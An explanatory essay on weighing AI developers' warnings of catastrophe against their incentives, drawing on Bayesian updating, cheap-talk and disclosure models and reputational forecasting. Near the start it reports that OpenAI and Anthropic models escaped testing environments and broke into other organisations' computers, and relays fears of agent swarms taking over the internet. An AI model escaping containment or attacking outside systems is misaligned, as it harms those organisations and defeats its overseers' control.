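# How much weight to give AI developers' risk warnings, given their incentives

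## Who warns about AI catastrophe, and why their incentives matter

A catastrophic-risk claim is a public statement about the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, loss of human control or damage of similar scale. Some of the best-known come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2023 more than 350 researchers and technology executives, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that experts still disagree about how likely such a disaster is and when it might happen.

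The people who warn of AI catastrophe usually have something at stake, and so do the people who dismiss their warnings. A listener therefore has to judge both how large the danger is and how much to trust the person describing it.

### The warnings of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had escaped testing environments and got into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. The public argument began in earnest on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had been a researcher for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon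 was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes both posts.

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

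*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with Amodei about slowing down, while President Trump played down the need for his government to hold the industry back. At the end of September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, though a single poll cannot show how much of that concern came from that month's headlines.

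In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour took the warnings to mean that the insiders' own work matters more than anything else and deserves enormous investment. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. In October the communication scholar Serazio (2026) made the sceptical case more carefully in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, granting that the risks can be real but holding that the warnings advertise the product whether or not the speakers intend it. Days later Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called the stories of a corporate scheme "clearly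 false", partly because Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before either company existed.

### Four kinds of speaker

The people in this quarrel speak from four positions.

- Developers, meaning the companies, their executives and their current staff, gain if a warning makes their product look powerful or brings in rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, and lose if it frightens customers or brings in rules that bind them too.
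- Critics of the warnings gain an audience and a name for seeing through hype, and lose that name if a serious disaster follows their reassurance.
- Academics gain attention, grants and influence if they are early about a real danger, and lose standing among colleagues if the alarm looks foolish.
- Former employees give up pay, shares and perhaps a future in the industry, and gain the freedom to speak and a public that wants to hear them.

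People do not fit neatly into these categories. Gary Marcus is an academic and also one of the most prominent critics of AI hype. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, says he is not worried, but Alexander points out that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. Coxon used to work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. He left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested but still holds shares in OpenAI, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

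The critics also want different things, so anyone who groups them together as sceptics will misjudge what each has to gain. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulation to sideline its competitors. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, objects that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present job losses and surveillance.

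### What counts as a forecast

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 100%, and a useful one also gives a date. For example, a mechanic might tell a car owner that the clutch has a 30% chance of failing within a year. Hubinger's estimate is roughly this kind of forecast, although "more than 10%" sets no upper limit. Coxon reports what other people believe, so a reader could accept the sentence and still think those people are wrong. Amodei gives a date and a sum of money but no probability, and describes what a swarm could do without predicting that one will do it.

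Two days after the resignation, Marcus (2026) drew a similar line in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He accepts that Coxon can testify to common thinking inside the two companies, but treats some of Coxon's other claims as speculation or as outside his expertise. Press reports differ on the source of the 10% estimate. Veiga credits it to Coxon, whereas VandeHei and Allen, like Nolan, quote it from Hubinger's own post. The difference matters a great deal for weighing incentives, because Coxon had just given up his Anthropic shares and Hubinger still worked there.

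Forecasts also depend on conditions that speakers often leave out. The mechanic's 30% may assume that the owner keeps driving as before. In his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with fixed odds, because he thinks the choices of developers and governments determine the size of the risk. If he is right, many warnings are forecasts of what happens when nobody heeds them, and a decade without a catastrophe would not by itself refute them.

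Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose the mechanic gives the 30% forecast to 200 owners. If about 60 of the clutches fail within the forecast period, he is well calibrated. If ten fail, he overstates the danger. One clutch is almost no evidence of his calibration, because a 30% forecast means the clutch will probably survive but may fail.

Claims about catastrophic AI risk are hard to check because there are no past cases to score them against. VandeHei and Allen call the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, describes the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control as "unusually ambiguous". Listeners therefore rely on what they know about the speaker, and the speaker's incentives are a large part of that.

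### Prior and posterior

A prior is the probability a listener holds before hearing a message, and a posterior is the probability after taking it into account. The car owner may know that the clutch fails in about one in ten cars of that model and age each year, and use that as the prior. After hearing the mechanic, the owner might settle on a posterior of one in four.

Two people can trust the September warnings equally and still disagree about the risk, because they started with different estimates. Someone who thought extinction from AI nearly impossible on 7 September and someone who thought it quite likely could both have treated Hubinger as honest and well informed, shifted their estimates in the same direction, and still disagreed. Disputes about whether to believe the developers are sometimes disputes about how likely catastrophe seemed beforehand, and examining the developers' motives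 won't settle those.

### False alarms, missed events and unequal losses

A false alarm is a warning of something that then does not happen, and a missed event is something that happens without a warning. A kitchen smoke detector can make either mistake, by going off over burnt toast or staying silent during a fire. Manufacturers make detectors sensitive because a false alarm annoys a household for a minute, while a missed fire at night can destroy the home and kill the people in it. Most of the alarms are false, but the detector is still worth having, and it is sensible to check when it goes off.

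People who speak in public also face an incentive asymmetry, meaning that they lose more from erring in one direction than in the other. A household bears the losses from its own detector's errors, but a speaker's losses can differ from the audience's. A false alarm or a missed event can hurt a company through lost sales, a lower share price, lawsuits and regulation, while the public is harmed in other ways, so the level of alarm that suits the company may be too high or too low for everyone else. With extinction, nobody would be left to blame the people who had said not to worry, whereas a false alarm can damage the reputation of the person who raised it for the rest of a career.

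### Saying what one does not believe, and believing what is not so

Strategic distortion is a gap between what a speaker believes and what the speaker says. Sincere bias is an error in the belief itself. A mechanic distorts strategically if he thinks a clutch has a 10% chance of failing but tells the car's owner 30% because he earns money on new clutches. Another mechanic might also tell the owner 30% but believe it, because he sees only cars with problems and has lost sight of how many old clutches last for years.

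The two mechanics need different remedies, though. If the owner pays for an inspection and promises to have any repair done elsewhere, the first mechanic no longer has a reason to exaggerate, but the second will still say 30%.

AI developers can be subject to both strategic distortion and sincere bias. People who already feared AI may have been more likely to go into safety research, while those who thought the fears silly may have gone elsewhere. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". If that is true, it rules out one kind of strategic distortion but not sincere bias. He also said that executives and senior researchers phrase things mildly for the press and express fear in private. If so, companies may sometimes understate the danger in public.

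### A motive is not a refutation

A speaker's motive for making a claim does not show that the claim is false. A mechanic who earns money replacing clutches may still be right that a customer's clutch is slipping. Logicians classify rejecting a claim because of the speaker's motive as a form of *ad hominem* argument, an attack on the person instead of the claim. Serazio avoids this mistake when he writes that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising.

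A motive changes how much the listener learns from hearing the claim. In the worst case, a mechanic tells every customer that the clutch is going. His warning carries no information, so the owner should set it aside and return to the prior of one in ten, not drop to zero. To go below one in ten, the owner would need a reason to think that this mechanic warns more often when clutches are sound than when they are worn. There can be such reasons in the case of AI. Someone might suspect that a company with a disappointing model talks up its dangers while a company with a truly dangerous one keeps quiet. But that is an additional claim, and evidence that companies want to make money isn't enough to support it.

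A speaker's incentives don't settle whether a claim is true. LeCun's company gives him a reason to reassure people, but he may still be right that there is little to fear. Coxon's lost shares are evidence that he means what he says, but they don't show that he has the odds right.

Analysts who work with unreliable sources already treat AI companies as interested parties. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an interview study on how public information might reveal a loss of control over AI, recommends doing so both when companies describe an AI system that has "gone rogue" and when they publish their own safety evaluations. It advises treating unverified reports as preliminary and examining company material for bias, which stops well short of discarding the material. VandeHei and Allen observe that insiders see models the public has not yet seen. Developers' employees get both their motive and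 their knowledge from their jobs, so a listener who ignores everyone with an interest will be left mostly with people who know less.

When someone with a stake in the matter makes a claim about catastrophic AI risk, a listener has to judge how much to adjust it, and in which direction. A developer may overstate risks in the hope of a high share price, or understate them for fear of regulators, lawsuits or ridicule. Which incentive is stronger can differ between a chief executive and a researcher at the same company. The right adjustment could be large or small, and it could mean treating the risk as greater than stated.

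## How to update on a warning from an interested source

How much a warning should change a listener's mind depends on how often the speaker would give the same warning if there were no danger. The mechanic who warns every customer is the extreme case, and most interested speakers are more selective. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much weight their warnings deserve.

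### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. With P standing for "the probability of", the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(warn if dangerous) / P(warn if safe)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the listener's estimate of the danger unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

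Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and then someone warns that it is. (All percentages here are illustrative.) An independent inspector, who gains nothing either way, issues warnings for 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the inspector's warning raises the odds of danger from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of about 47%. A consultant who sells protection against dangerous systems gains from alarm, and issues warnings for 90% of dangerous systems and 60% of safe ones. The ratio is only 1.5, so the consultant's warning raises the probability to about 14%. The maker's own sales manager gains from silence, and issues warnings for 30% of dangerous systems and 1% of safe ones. The ratio is 30, so the manager's warning raises the probability to about 77%.

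| Speaker | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Listener's probability after a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector (disinterested) | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% | 2% |
| Consultant (gains from alarm) | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Sales manager (gains from silence) | 30% | 1% | 30 | 77% | 7% |

Counting cases gives the same answers. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are dangerous. The consultant warns about 90 of those and also about 540 safe ones, so only one warning in seven is right. The sales manager issues 39 warnings, and 30 of them are right.

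Both the consultant and the sales manager have a motive, but the listener should take the consultant's warning less seriously than the inspector's and the sales manager's more seriously. The listener therefore needs to know whether a speaker's interest favors warning or staying silent, not just that the interest exists, because a motive to stay silent gives a warning more weight.

The listener should also update on silence, lowering the estimate from 10% to about 2% if the inspector says nothing, 3% if the consultant does and 7% if the sales manager does. The consultant warns so readily that silence is quite reassuring. The sales manager would probably have kept quiet about a dangerous system too, so silence is only weak evidence of safety. Over many systems the inspector is still the most useful of the three, since the sales manager says nothing about 70 of the 100 dangerous ones.

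The 77% after the sales manager's warning depends heavily on the 1% rate of false warnings, which nobody can measure precisely in practice. If the manager warned about 5% of safe systems, perhaps because of a private quarrel with the company, the ratio would fall from 30 to 6 and the listener would end at 40%, below the inspector's figure. An argument that a warning goes against the speaker's interest therefore has to be close to conclusive to justify so large an update. The result also depends on the prior. A listener who started at 1% would reach only about 7% after the inspector's warning and 23% after the sales manager's.

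Lies and honest mistakes count the same under Bayes' rule. A warning from a researcher who sincerely sees catastrophe in every new model has a likelihood ratio near 1, and so does a warning from a salesman who invents a catastrophe for every model. Unlike the researcher, the salesman will change what he says once he notices that listeners have started to discount it.

### Cheap talk

Game theorists use models of cheap talk to study speakers who adapt in this way. Cheap talk means messages that take no money or effort to send and that nobody can check when they hear them. The theorists look for an equilibrium, where neither the speaker nor the listener could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

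In the worst case, the speaker always wants the listener to be more alarmed, whatever the truth. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9 Cheap Talk*, proves that such a speaker can convey nothing. If two messages left the listener with different levels of alarm, every speaker would send the more alarming one, and the listener would learn nothing from it. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, makes the same argument about job applicants. If all of them can claim at no cost to be highly skilled, all of them will, and employers will offer everyone the same wage. The consultant in the example can't be quite this kind of speaker, because they stay quiet about 40% of safe systems. Something must be restraining them, such as conscience, a wish to be accurate or concern for reputation.

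Most speakers fall somewhere between this and full agreement with the listener. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that such a speaker can credibly report only a broad range in which the truth lies. The ranges get wider as the two sides' interests diverge, until no message is credible.

Lecturers usually teach the result with a numerical example. The severity of a danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The speaker knows the severity, but the listener chooses a level of precaution on the same scale without knowing it. The listener wants precaution to equal severity, while the speaker wants it to exceed severity by a fixed amount b, the speaker's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen level and the level they want.

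Suppose the bias b is 0.05. If the listener took every number at face value, a speaker who saw a severity of 0.30 would report 0.35. A listener who noticed this would subtract 0.05, so the speaker would report 0.40, and the listener would have to subtract more. Reports of exact numbers therefore never become stable. Broad categories can, because exaggerating by a whole category may raise the listener's estimate so far that the speaker would do better to report honestly.

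A speaker who sees a severity exactly on the line between two categories must find both equally attractive, or the line would move. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, shows that this condition makes each category wider than the one below it by 4b. With b at 0.05, that allows three categories, with widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the dividing lines fall at 2/15 and 7/15. The listener chooses the midpoint of the reported category, which is about 0.07 for "low", 0.30 for "medium" and 0.73 for "high". A speaker who sees 0.40 wants precaution of 0.45, which is closer to 0.30 than to 0.73, so the speaker honestly says "medium".

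The number of credible messages is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The table gives N for several biases. The last column shows how much of the listener's uncertainty the messages remove. Uncertainty here is the average squared error of the listener's best guess.

| Speaker's bias b | Credible messages | Where the dividing lines fall | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
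| 0.01 | 7 | six lines, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

With only one message the speaker always says the same thing, and the listener learns nothing.

The categories are narrow at the mild end and wide at the alarming end, so a speaker who leans towards alarm can draw fine distinctions among small dangers but can only be vague about large ones. A speaker who leans towards reassurance does the reverse, giving precise reports of serious trouble and vague ones when things are going well. Smith notes that firms that want a higher share price similarly give more precise information when they are performing badly.

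In the example, the listener's average level of precaution equals the average severity whatever the speaker's bias, so a biased speaker can't raise it. The bias only leaves the listener worse informed, which hurts the speaker too. Both would be better off if the speaker could promise to be honest and be believed.

This changes when the listener has only two options. Smith works through such a case, which might stand for a legislator voting on whether to pause AI development. Suppose the legislator wants a pause only if severity is above 0.5, while an adviser with a bias of 0.1 wants one whenever it is above 0.4, and says "pause" in all those cases. The legislator works out that severity averages 0.7 when the adviser says "pause", and so votes for one. Despite knowing about the bias, the legislator votes for a pause 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfectly informed legislator.

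A speaker with a stake in the listener's response can sometimes be completely honest. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, considers a danger that can take only four values, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. When the values are equally likely, a speaker with a small enough bias reports the exact one, because claiming even the next value up would overshoot what the speaker wants the listener to believe. With a bias of 3/16, the speaker is no longer always honest, since one who sees 0 would rather the listener believed 1/4. A question with a few widely separated answers, such as whether a model got out of its test environment, may therefore get a more honest answer than a request for a percentage.

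Comparisons can also be credible. Sobel describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, who found that listeners might believe a speaker's claim that one thing is greater than another even if they wouldn't believe the speaker about the size of either. On this account, someone who always wants more alarm could still be trusted to say whether cyberattacks or engineered diseases are the greater worry. Wolitzky doubts that results like this are robust. They require the speaker to have no preference between the two answers, and a researcher who works on cyberattacks probably has one.

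Crawford and Sobel's theorem still stands. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one. The model is a weaker guide to how people behave, partly because it always allows an equilibrium in which speakers say nothing meaningful and listeners ignore them, even when both want the same thing. Experimental results also differ from its predictions. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, summarise studies in which human speakers revealed more than the theory predicts, while listeners sometimes gave biased messages too much weight and sometimes too little. A listener who assumes that everything an interested speaker says is meaningless will therefore miss real information.

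### Known and unknown bias

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows the speaker's bias exactly and still loses information, because the speaker adapts to every correction. A constant bias is much easier to correct. Suppose an engineer, out of temperament or habit, always states a risk 20 percentage points higher than he believes it to be. A listener who knows this can hear "50%", subtract 20 and recover the engineer's real estimate of 30%. (The method fails when his estimate is above 80%, because he can't state a risk above 100%.) Subtraction can also correct deliberate exaggeration if something, such as a penalty that grows with the size of the lie, keeps the exaggeration predictable. Smith points out that this has an odd legal consequence, since an investor who sees through a company's inflated statement hasn't acted on it and so has no case for damages.

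A warning is less informative when the listener doesn't know how biased its source is. Suppose half of all engineers report honestly and the other half add 40 points. The average exaggeration is still 20 points, so a listener who hears "50%" might subtract 20 as before and settle on 30%. But an honest engineer who says 50% believes 50%, and an exaggerating one believes 10%. Subtracting the average bias gives the right answer on average across many engineers, but it leaves the listener 20 points off each time.

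The same problem arises when a listener doesn't know whether a warning comes from the inspector or the consultant. If the listener thought the two equally likely before hearing it, the probability that the warning is true is about 21%, not the 31% midway between the inspector's 47% and the consultant's 14%. The consultant warns much more often, so the warning is itself evidence that the consultant is speaking, and the listener should now be 79% sure of that.

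The listener is worse off not knowing which way the speaker's interest pushes. If the speaker is equally likely to be the consultant or the sales manager, a listener who hears a warning should end up at a probability of about 18%. That is much closer to the consultant's 14% than to the sales manager's 77%, because the consultant gives 94% of their combined warnings. AI developers' interests push both ways, so a warning that would be strong evidence from a company known to fear alarm becomes weak evidence if there is a fair chance that the company welcomes alarm.

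Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied this kind of uncertainty when a speaker chooses messages strategically. In their model, investors don't know whether a financial analyst wants to inform them or has other motives. Any uncertainty about this, however slight, prevents the analyst from revealing everything. Analysts end up giving broad ratings, like the buy, hold and sell that brokerages use, even though nothing in the model requires them to. Under certain conditions an honest analyst can credibly deliver bad news about a company, but can never credibly deliver good news, because an analyst who wants to push up the price would also deliver good news.

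The same reasoning may apply to warnings about AI. If so, when the public suspects speakers of wanting alarm, an honest speaker can persuade people that a danger is small but will struggle to persuade them that it is large. When the public suspects speakers of playing dangers down, people will believe an honest warning but not honest reassurance. In both cases, people doubt some honest claims because of other speakers' motives.

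### Evidence that a speaker can hide but not fake

Speakers can sometimes make a verifiable disclosure, such as a test result or an incident log, which the listener or someone the listener trusts can check. The speaker can then keep quiet but can't lie. In Sobel's example, a pianist with a piano in the room can prove that she plays at least as well as she just did, but she can't prove that she plays no better, because she might be holding back.

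Grossman and Milgrom showed independently in 1981 that this can force a speaker to reveal everything, even when speaker and listener have different aims. Economists call the argument unravelling, and Jiang explains it with a manager who wants to sell a company for as much as possible. The company's value is somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the manager can prove what it is. Suppose buyers pay the average of 0.5 for any company whose manager stays silent. Then every manager with a company worth more than 0.5 will prove it. Buyers work out that the remaining companies are worth less than 0.5, and now pay 0.25 for them. Managers with companies worth between 0.25 and 0.5 then prove their value, the price for the rest drops to 0.125, and so on until only the manager of the worst company has any reason to stay silent. Buyers can therefore assume that a company whose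 manager stays silent has the lowest possible value.

An AI developer with a verifiable safety score would be in the same position. If everyone knew that every developer had taken the test and could publish its score for free, those with good scores would publish first, then those with middling scores, and the public could safely assume that the rest had the worst scores.

The argument holds only if disclosure is free and outsiders are sure that the evidence exists. Jiang explains what happens when either condition fails, starting with costly disclosure, which Verrecchia analysed in 1983. Suppose it costs 0.1 to prove a company's value, perhaps because rivals learn something useful from the proof. A manager whose company is worth 0.2 then gets 0.1 after paying to disclose. Every company worth less than 0.2 stays silent, and those companies are worth 0.1 on average, so a manager who stays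 silent also gets 0.1. The process stops there, and the worst fifth of companies never disclose. A higher cost keeps more companies silent.

The other failure, studied by Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988), is that the evidence may not exist. An honest manager without evidence has to stay silent, so buyers can't treat silence as proof of the worst, and managers with bad news can stay silent too. In the same example, if there is a 10% chance that a manager has no evidence, every informed manager whose company is worth less than about 0.24 stays silent. Even with a 1% chance, those whose companies are worth less than about 0.09 do.

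Companies have hidden real dangers in this way. Marinovic and Varas (2016) describe how the drug company GSK concealed two internal studies of its diabetes drug Avandia. Prescriptions and GSK's share price fell sharply after other researchers published an analysis of the drug in 2007. Their other example is Toyota, which paid a $1.2 billion penalty to settle a criminal investigation into how it had handled cars that accelerated unintentionally. A regulator who doesn't know that a study exists can't infer anything from a company's failure to publish it. A rule requiring companies to register every safety test before running it would make such concealment much harder, because silence about a registered test would look suspicious.

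Staying silent also hides bad news less well as outsiders become surer that a company must know something. Jiang therefore predicts that companies will be more willing to release bad news shortly before a date when everyone expects them to have figures, and after bad news has come out elsewhere, including from their rivals. The July 2026 disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, about a week apart, fit the second prediction. But disclosures can come close together for other reasons, including chance, so the timing is only weak evidence for it.

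Sobel's version of the unravelling theorem also assumes that every speaker wants to push the listener in the same direction, as every manager wants a higher price. AI developers may not fit this assumption. A company that wants investors to think its model is powerful could hold back a test that makes the model look harmless, and one that fears regulators could hold back a test that makes it look dangerous. Outsiders would see silence in both cases and would not know which kind of result to suspect.

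## How concern for reputation bends forecasts

A speaker can distort a forecast without wanting to alarm or reassure anyone. An economist at a bank may not care what clients do with her forecast, as long as they think she is good at her job. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that wanting to look accurate can still distort forecasts. Forecasters who want to look well informed have a reason to stay too close to what everyone already expects, while those who compete to be the most accurate have a reason to move too far from it.

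### The honest forecast

In their model, forecasters predict a quantity x that nobody knows yet but everyone will see later. Public information gives x an expected value of μ, with a precision of ν. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a larger ν means that the public is surer. Each forecaster also has a private signal s, which equals x plus a random error and has a precision of τ. All the distributions are normal, the familiar bell curve. The best estimate of x is a weighted average of the public and private information:

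honest forecast = μ + w × (s − μ), where w = τ / (τ + ν)

Suppose the economist is forecasting how much a country's exports will change next year. The public expects no change, so μ is 0. Her private survey of firms points to a rise of 10%, so s is 10. The survey is as reliable as the public information, so ν and τ are equal. Only their ratio affects the weight, so we can set both to 1. Then w is one half, and her honest forecast is a rise of 5%.

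### Why wanting to look well informed rules out full honesty

Clients can get public information for free, so they want to hire forecasters whose private information is good. Once the export figures are out, clients infer the private signal behind each forecast and compare it with them.

If they take the economist's 5% at face value, they will deduce that her survey pointed to 10%. But she expects exports to rise by only 5%, so she expects the survey to look five points out. She would make a better impression if clients thought it had pointed to 5%. An honest economist with that survey would forecast 2.5%, so she forecasts 2.5%. In effect she applies the weight twice:

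shaded forecast = μ + w² × (s − μ)

This works only as long as clients don't notice. If they knew about the shading, they would read 2.5% as a sign of a 10% survey, and she would have to say 1.25% to suggest a 5% one. Each time they catch up, she halves the number again. No rule that gives every survey result its own number can last under this pressure, and full honesty is such a rule. In *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty fails for almost any way in which an expert's ability might affect the quality of the signal. One exception is when there is no public information, because the honest forecast is then the signal itself and there is nothing to shade it towards.

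The economist's interests conflict with her clients' because she wants credit for the public information and they want to strip it out. Unlike the speaker in Crawford and Sobel's model, she isn't trying to change their decisions.

She can still credibly tell them whether her survey points above or below what the public expects. Someone whose survey points up thinks a rise more likely than a fall, and since clients will see the outcome, she does best to say "up". But in the version that Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002) analyse in *Professional Advice*, she can't credibly say how far up, because she can send at most two distinct credible messages, however many words she has to choose from. Clients who understand this end up with a vague forecast rather than one that leans towards the public view. In the export example, an honest number would remove half of their uncertainty (again the average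 squared error of their best guess), while "up" or "down" removes only 32%.

So wanting to look like a good forecaster makes people worse at forecasting. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention, with some irony, a 1995 report in *The Economist* that a group of London dustmen, who had no reputation as forecasters to protect, had predicted the economy surprisingly well.

### Unlikely dangers

The same logic has a worse result when the forecast is about a danger. Suppose an engineer's test of a new system is right 70% of the time, and the public thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous. The test comes out "dangerous". By Bayes' rule the chance is now 37%, nearly twice what the public believes. But the system is still more likely to be safe, so the engineer will probably look better later if people think his test came out "safe", and he tells them it did. Letting him say "37%" wouldn't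 help, because listeners could work out from it that the test came out "dangerous".

With a test of that quality, the engineer can be honest only if the public's estimate lies between 30% and 70%. Outside that range he agrees with the public whatever the test shows, so listeners learn nothing from him. Even an engineer with no shares in the company and no fear of regulators would therefore withhold a warning if the public already thought disaster unlikely, and would withhold reassurance if the public already thought it 80% likely.

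### Following other forecasters

Forecasters may also shift their forecasts towards each other's. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) describes the best-known account of this, which Scharfstein and Stein proposed in 1990. Two managers decide one after the other whether to make an investment, and neither knows how able he is. Able managers tend to get the same signals because they are seeing the same truth, while poor managers' signals are noise. If the second manager disagrees with the first, that suggests at least one of them is poor. To protect his reputation, he therefore copies the first manager and ignores his own information.

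Ottaviani and Sørensen later found that forecasters will herd as long as early forecasts become part of what the public knows, even if able people don't get matching signals. Suppose several engineers test the system in turn, and the public starts out thinking it 50% likely to be dangerous. The first reports "dangerous", raising the public's estimate to 70%, and the second does the same, raising it to 84%. A third engineer whose test comes out "safe" would still think the danger 70% likely, so he says "dangerous" too, as does everyone after him.

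If engineers follow the first two who speak, a hundred could agree while giving the public no more information than those two did. Some signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction from AI may have followed others and some may have reached that view alone, and the length of the list doesn't show how many there were of each. A signatory who published the same worry years earlier, when few people shared it, is better evidence than one who joined late.

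### Competing to be the most accurate

Newspapers such as the *Wall Street Journal* rank forecasters by accuracy, and the winner gets far more attention than anyone else. Ottaviani and Sørensen model this as a contest in which the closest forecast wins and forecasters who tie share the prize. When there are very many contestants, a forecaster's expected prize is the chance that their forecast is exactly right divided by the number of others who made the same forecast.

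Being right about an unsurprising outcome is worth little, because many rivals will also be right. Suppose all the other economists forecast honestly. If the economist with the 10% survey moves a little above 5%, her chance of being right hardly changes, because a bell curve is flat at the top, but the number of people she would share the prize with drops at once. In this example, she would do best to forecast 10%. But if every rival reported a raw survey result, the same number of them would be right whatever happened. She would then gain nothing by moving away from her honest forecast of 5%, and would do best to give it.

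The contest settles between these two points, with this weight on the private signal:

contest weight = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / (2ν)

When ν and τ are both 1, the contest weight is 0.62, and the economist forecasts 6.2%. The contest weight is greater than the honest one whenever the public has some information.

The exaggeration lasts even when everyone expects it, because clients' opinions don't affect who wins the contest. It does less harm than the shading. Clients who know the rule can divide 6.2% by 0.62 to recover the survey result of 10%, then work out the honest forecast. They would go wrong only if they took the 6.2% at face value or misjudged how much she wanted to win.

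### Which pull is stronger

Most forecasters want both a good reputation and first place. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives in a single model and find that forecasters exaggerate when winning matters more to them and shade their forecasts toward the consensus when reputation does. They forecast honestly only if the two motives happen to cancel out. If the concern for reputation is strong enough, precise numbers stop being credible.

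Shading also depends on forecasters not knowing how good their own information is. An economist who knows how good her survey is has a reason to exaggerate, even without a contest. If her survey were three times as reliable as the public information, her honest forecast would be 7.5%, not 5%. A bold forecast is therefore a sign of a good survey, and someone with a mediocre survey may make one to seem better informed. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, experts who know their own ability exaggerate if listeners take a forecast to be the expert's honest best estimate. If listeners take it to be the raw signal, these experts still shade, though the ablest do so least. Marinovic and colleagues add that exaggeration tends to outweigh shading when the public is already fairly sure of the answer, because an extreme forecast then stands out more.

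This may be why forecasters' boldness varies with age. Young forecasters know little about their own talent, so we would expect them to stay close to the consensus and older ones to be bolder. Lamont found in 2002 that older and more established economic forecasters did make more extreme predictions, which were also less accurate. But Prendergast and Stole predicted that among managers who repeatedly decide the same question in public, the young would be impetuous and the veterans cautious. Age alone is therefore a poor guide to how bold a forecaster will be.

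### A laboratory test

Outside a laboratory, researchers can rarely see what forecasters privately know. The experiment in *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) controlled this information by using balls with a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. The core stood for the truth and the shell for the forecaster's information. Each ball was equally likely to come from either of two urns, one in which shell and core always matched and one in which the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's.

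Some of the 94 participants acted as reporters and the rest as evaluators. Each reporter committed in advance either to report the shell's colour truthfully or to say "blue" even when it was orange. The evaluator then saw the report and the core, and judged how likely the ball was to have come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when the evaluator judged this more likely.

In some rounds, six of the ten cores in each urn were blue, and an orange shell meant a two-in-three chance of an orange core. A reporter whom the evaluator trusted therefore did best by telling the truth. In other rounds, eight of the ten cores were blue. A core with an orange shell was still blue four times out of seven, so that reporter did better by lying.

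Among experienced players, reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time when six cores were blue and 37% when eight were. The change was in the expected direction, but many reporters didn't behave as the theory predicts. About 41% mostly misreported in both conditions, and 30% mostly told the truth in both, even when it cost them money. Only 15% switched as the incentives changed. Unlike speakers in most other cheap-talk experiments, the reporters often concealed information when honesty could have earned them more.

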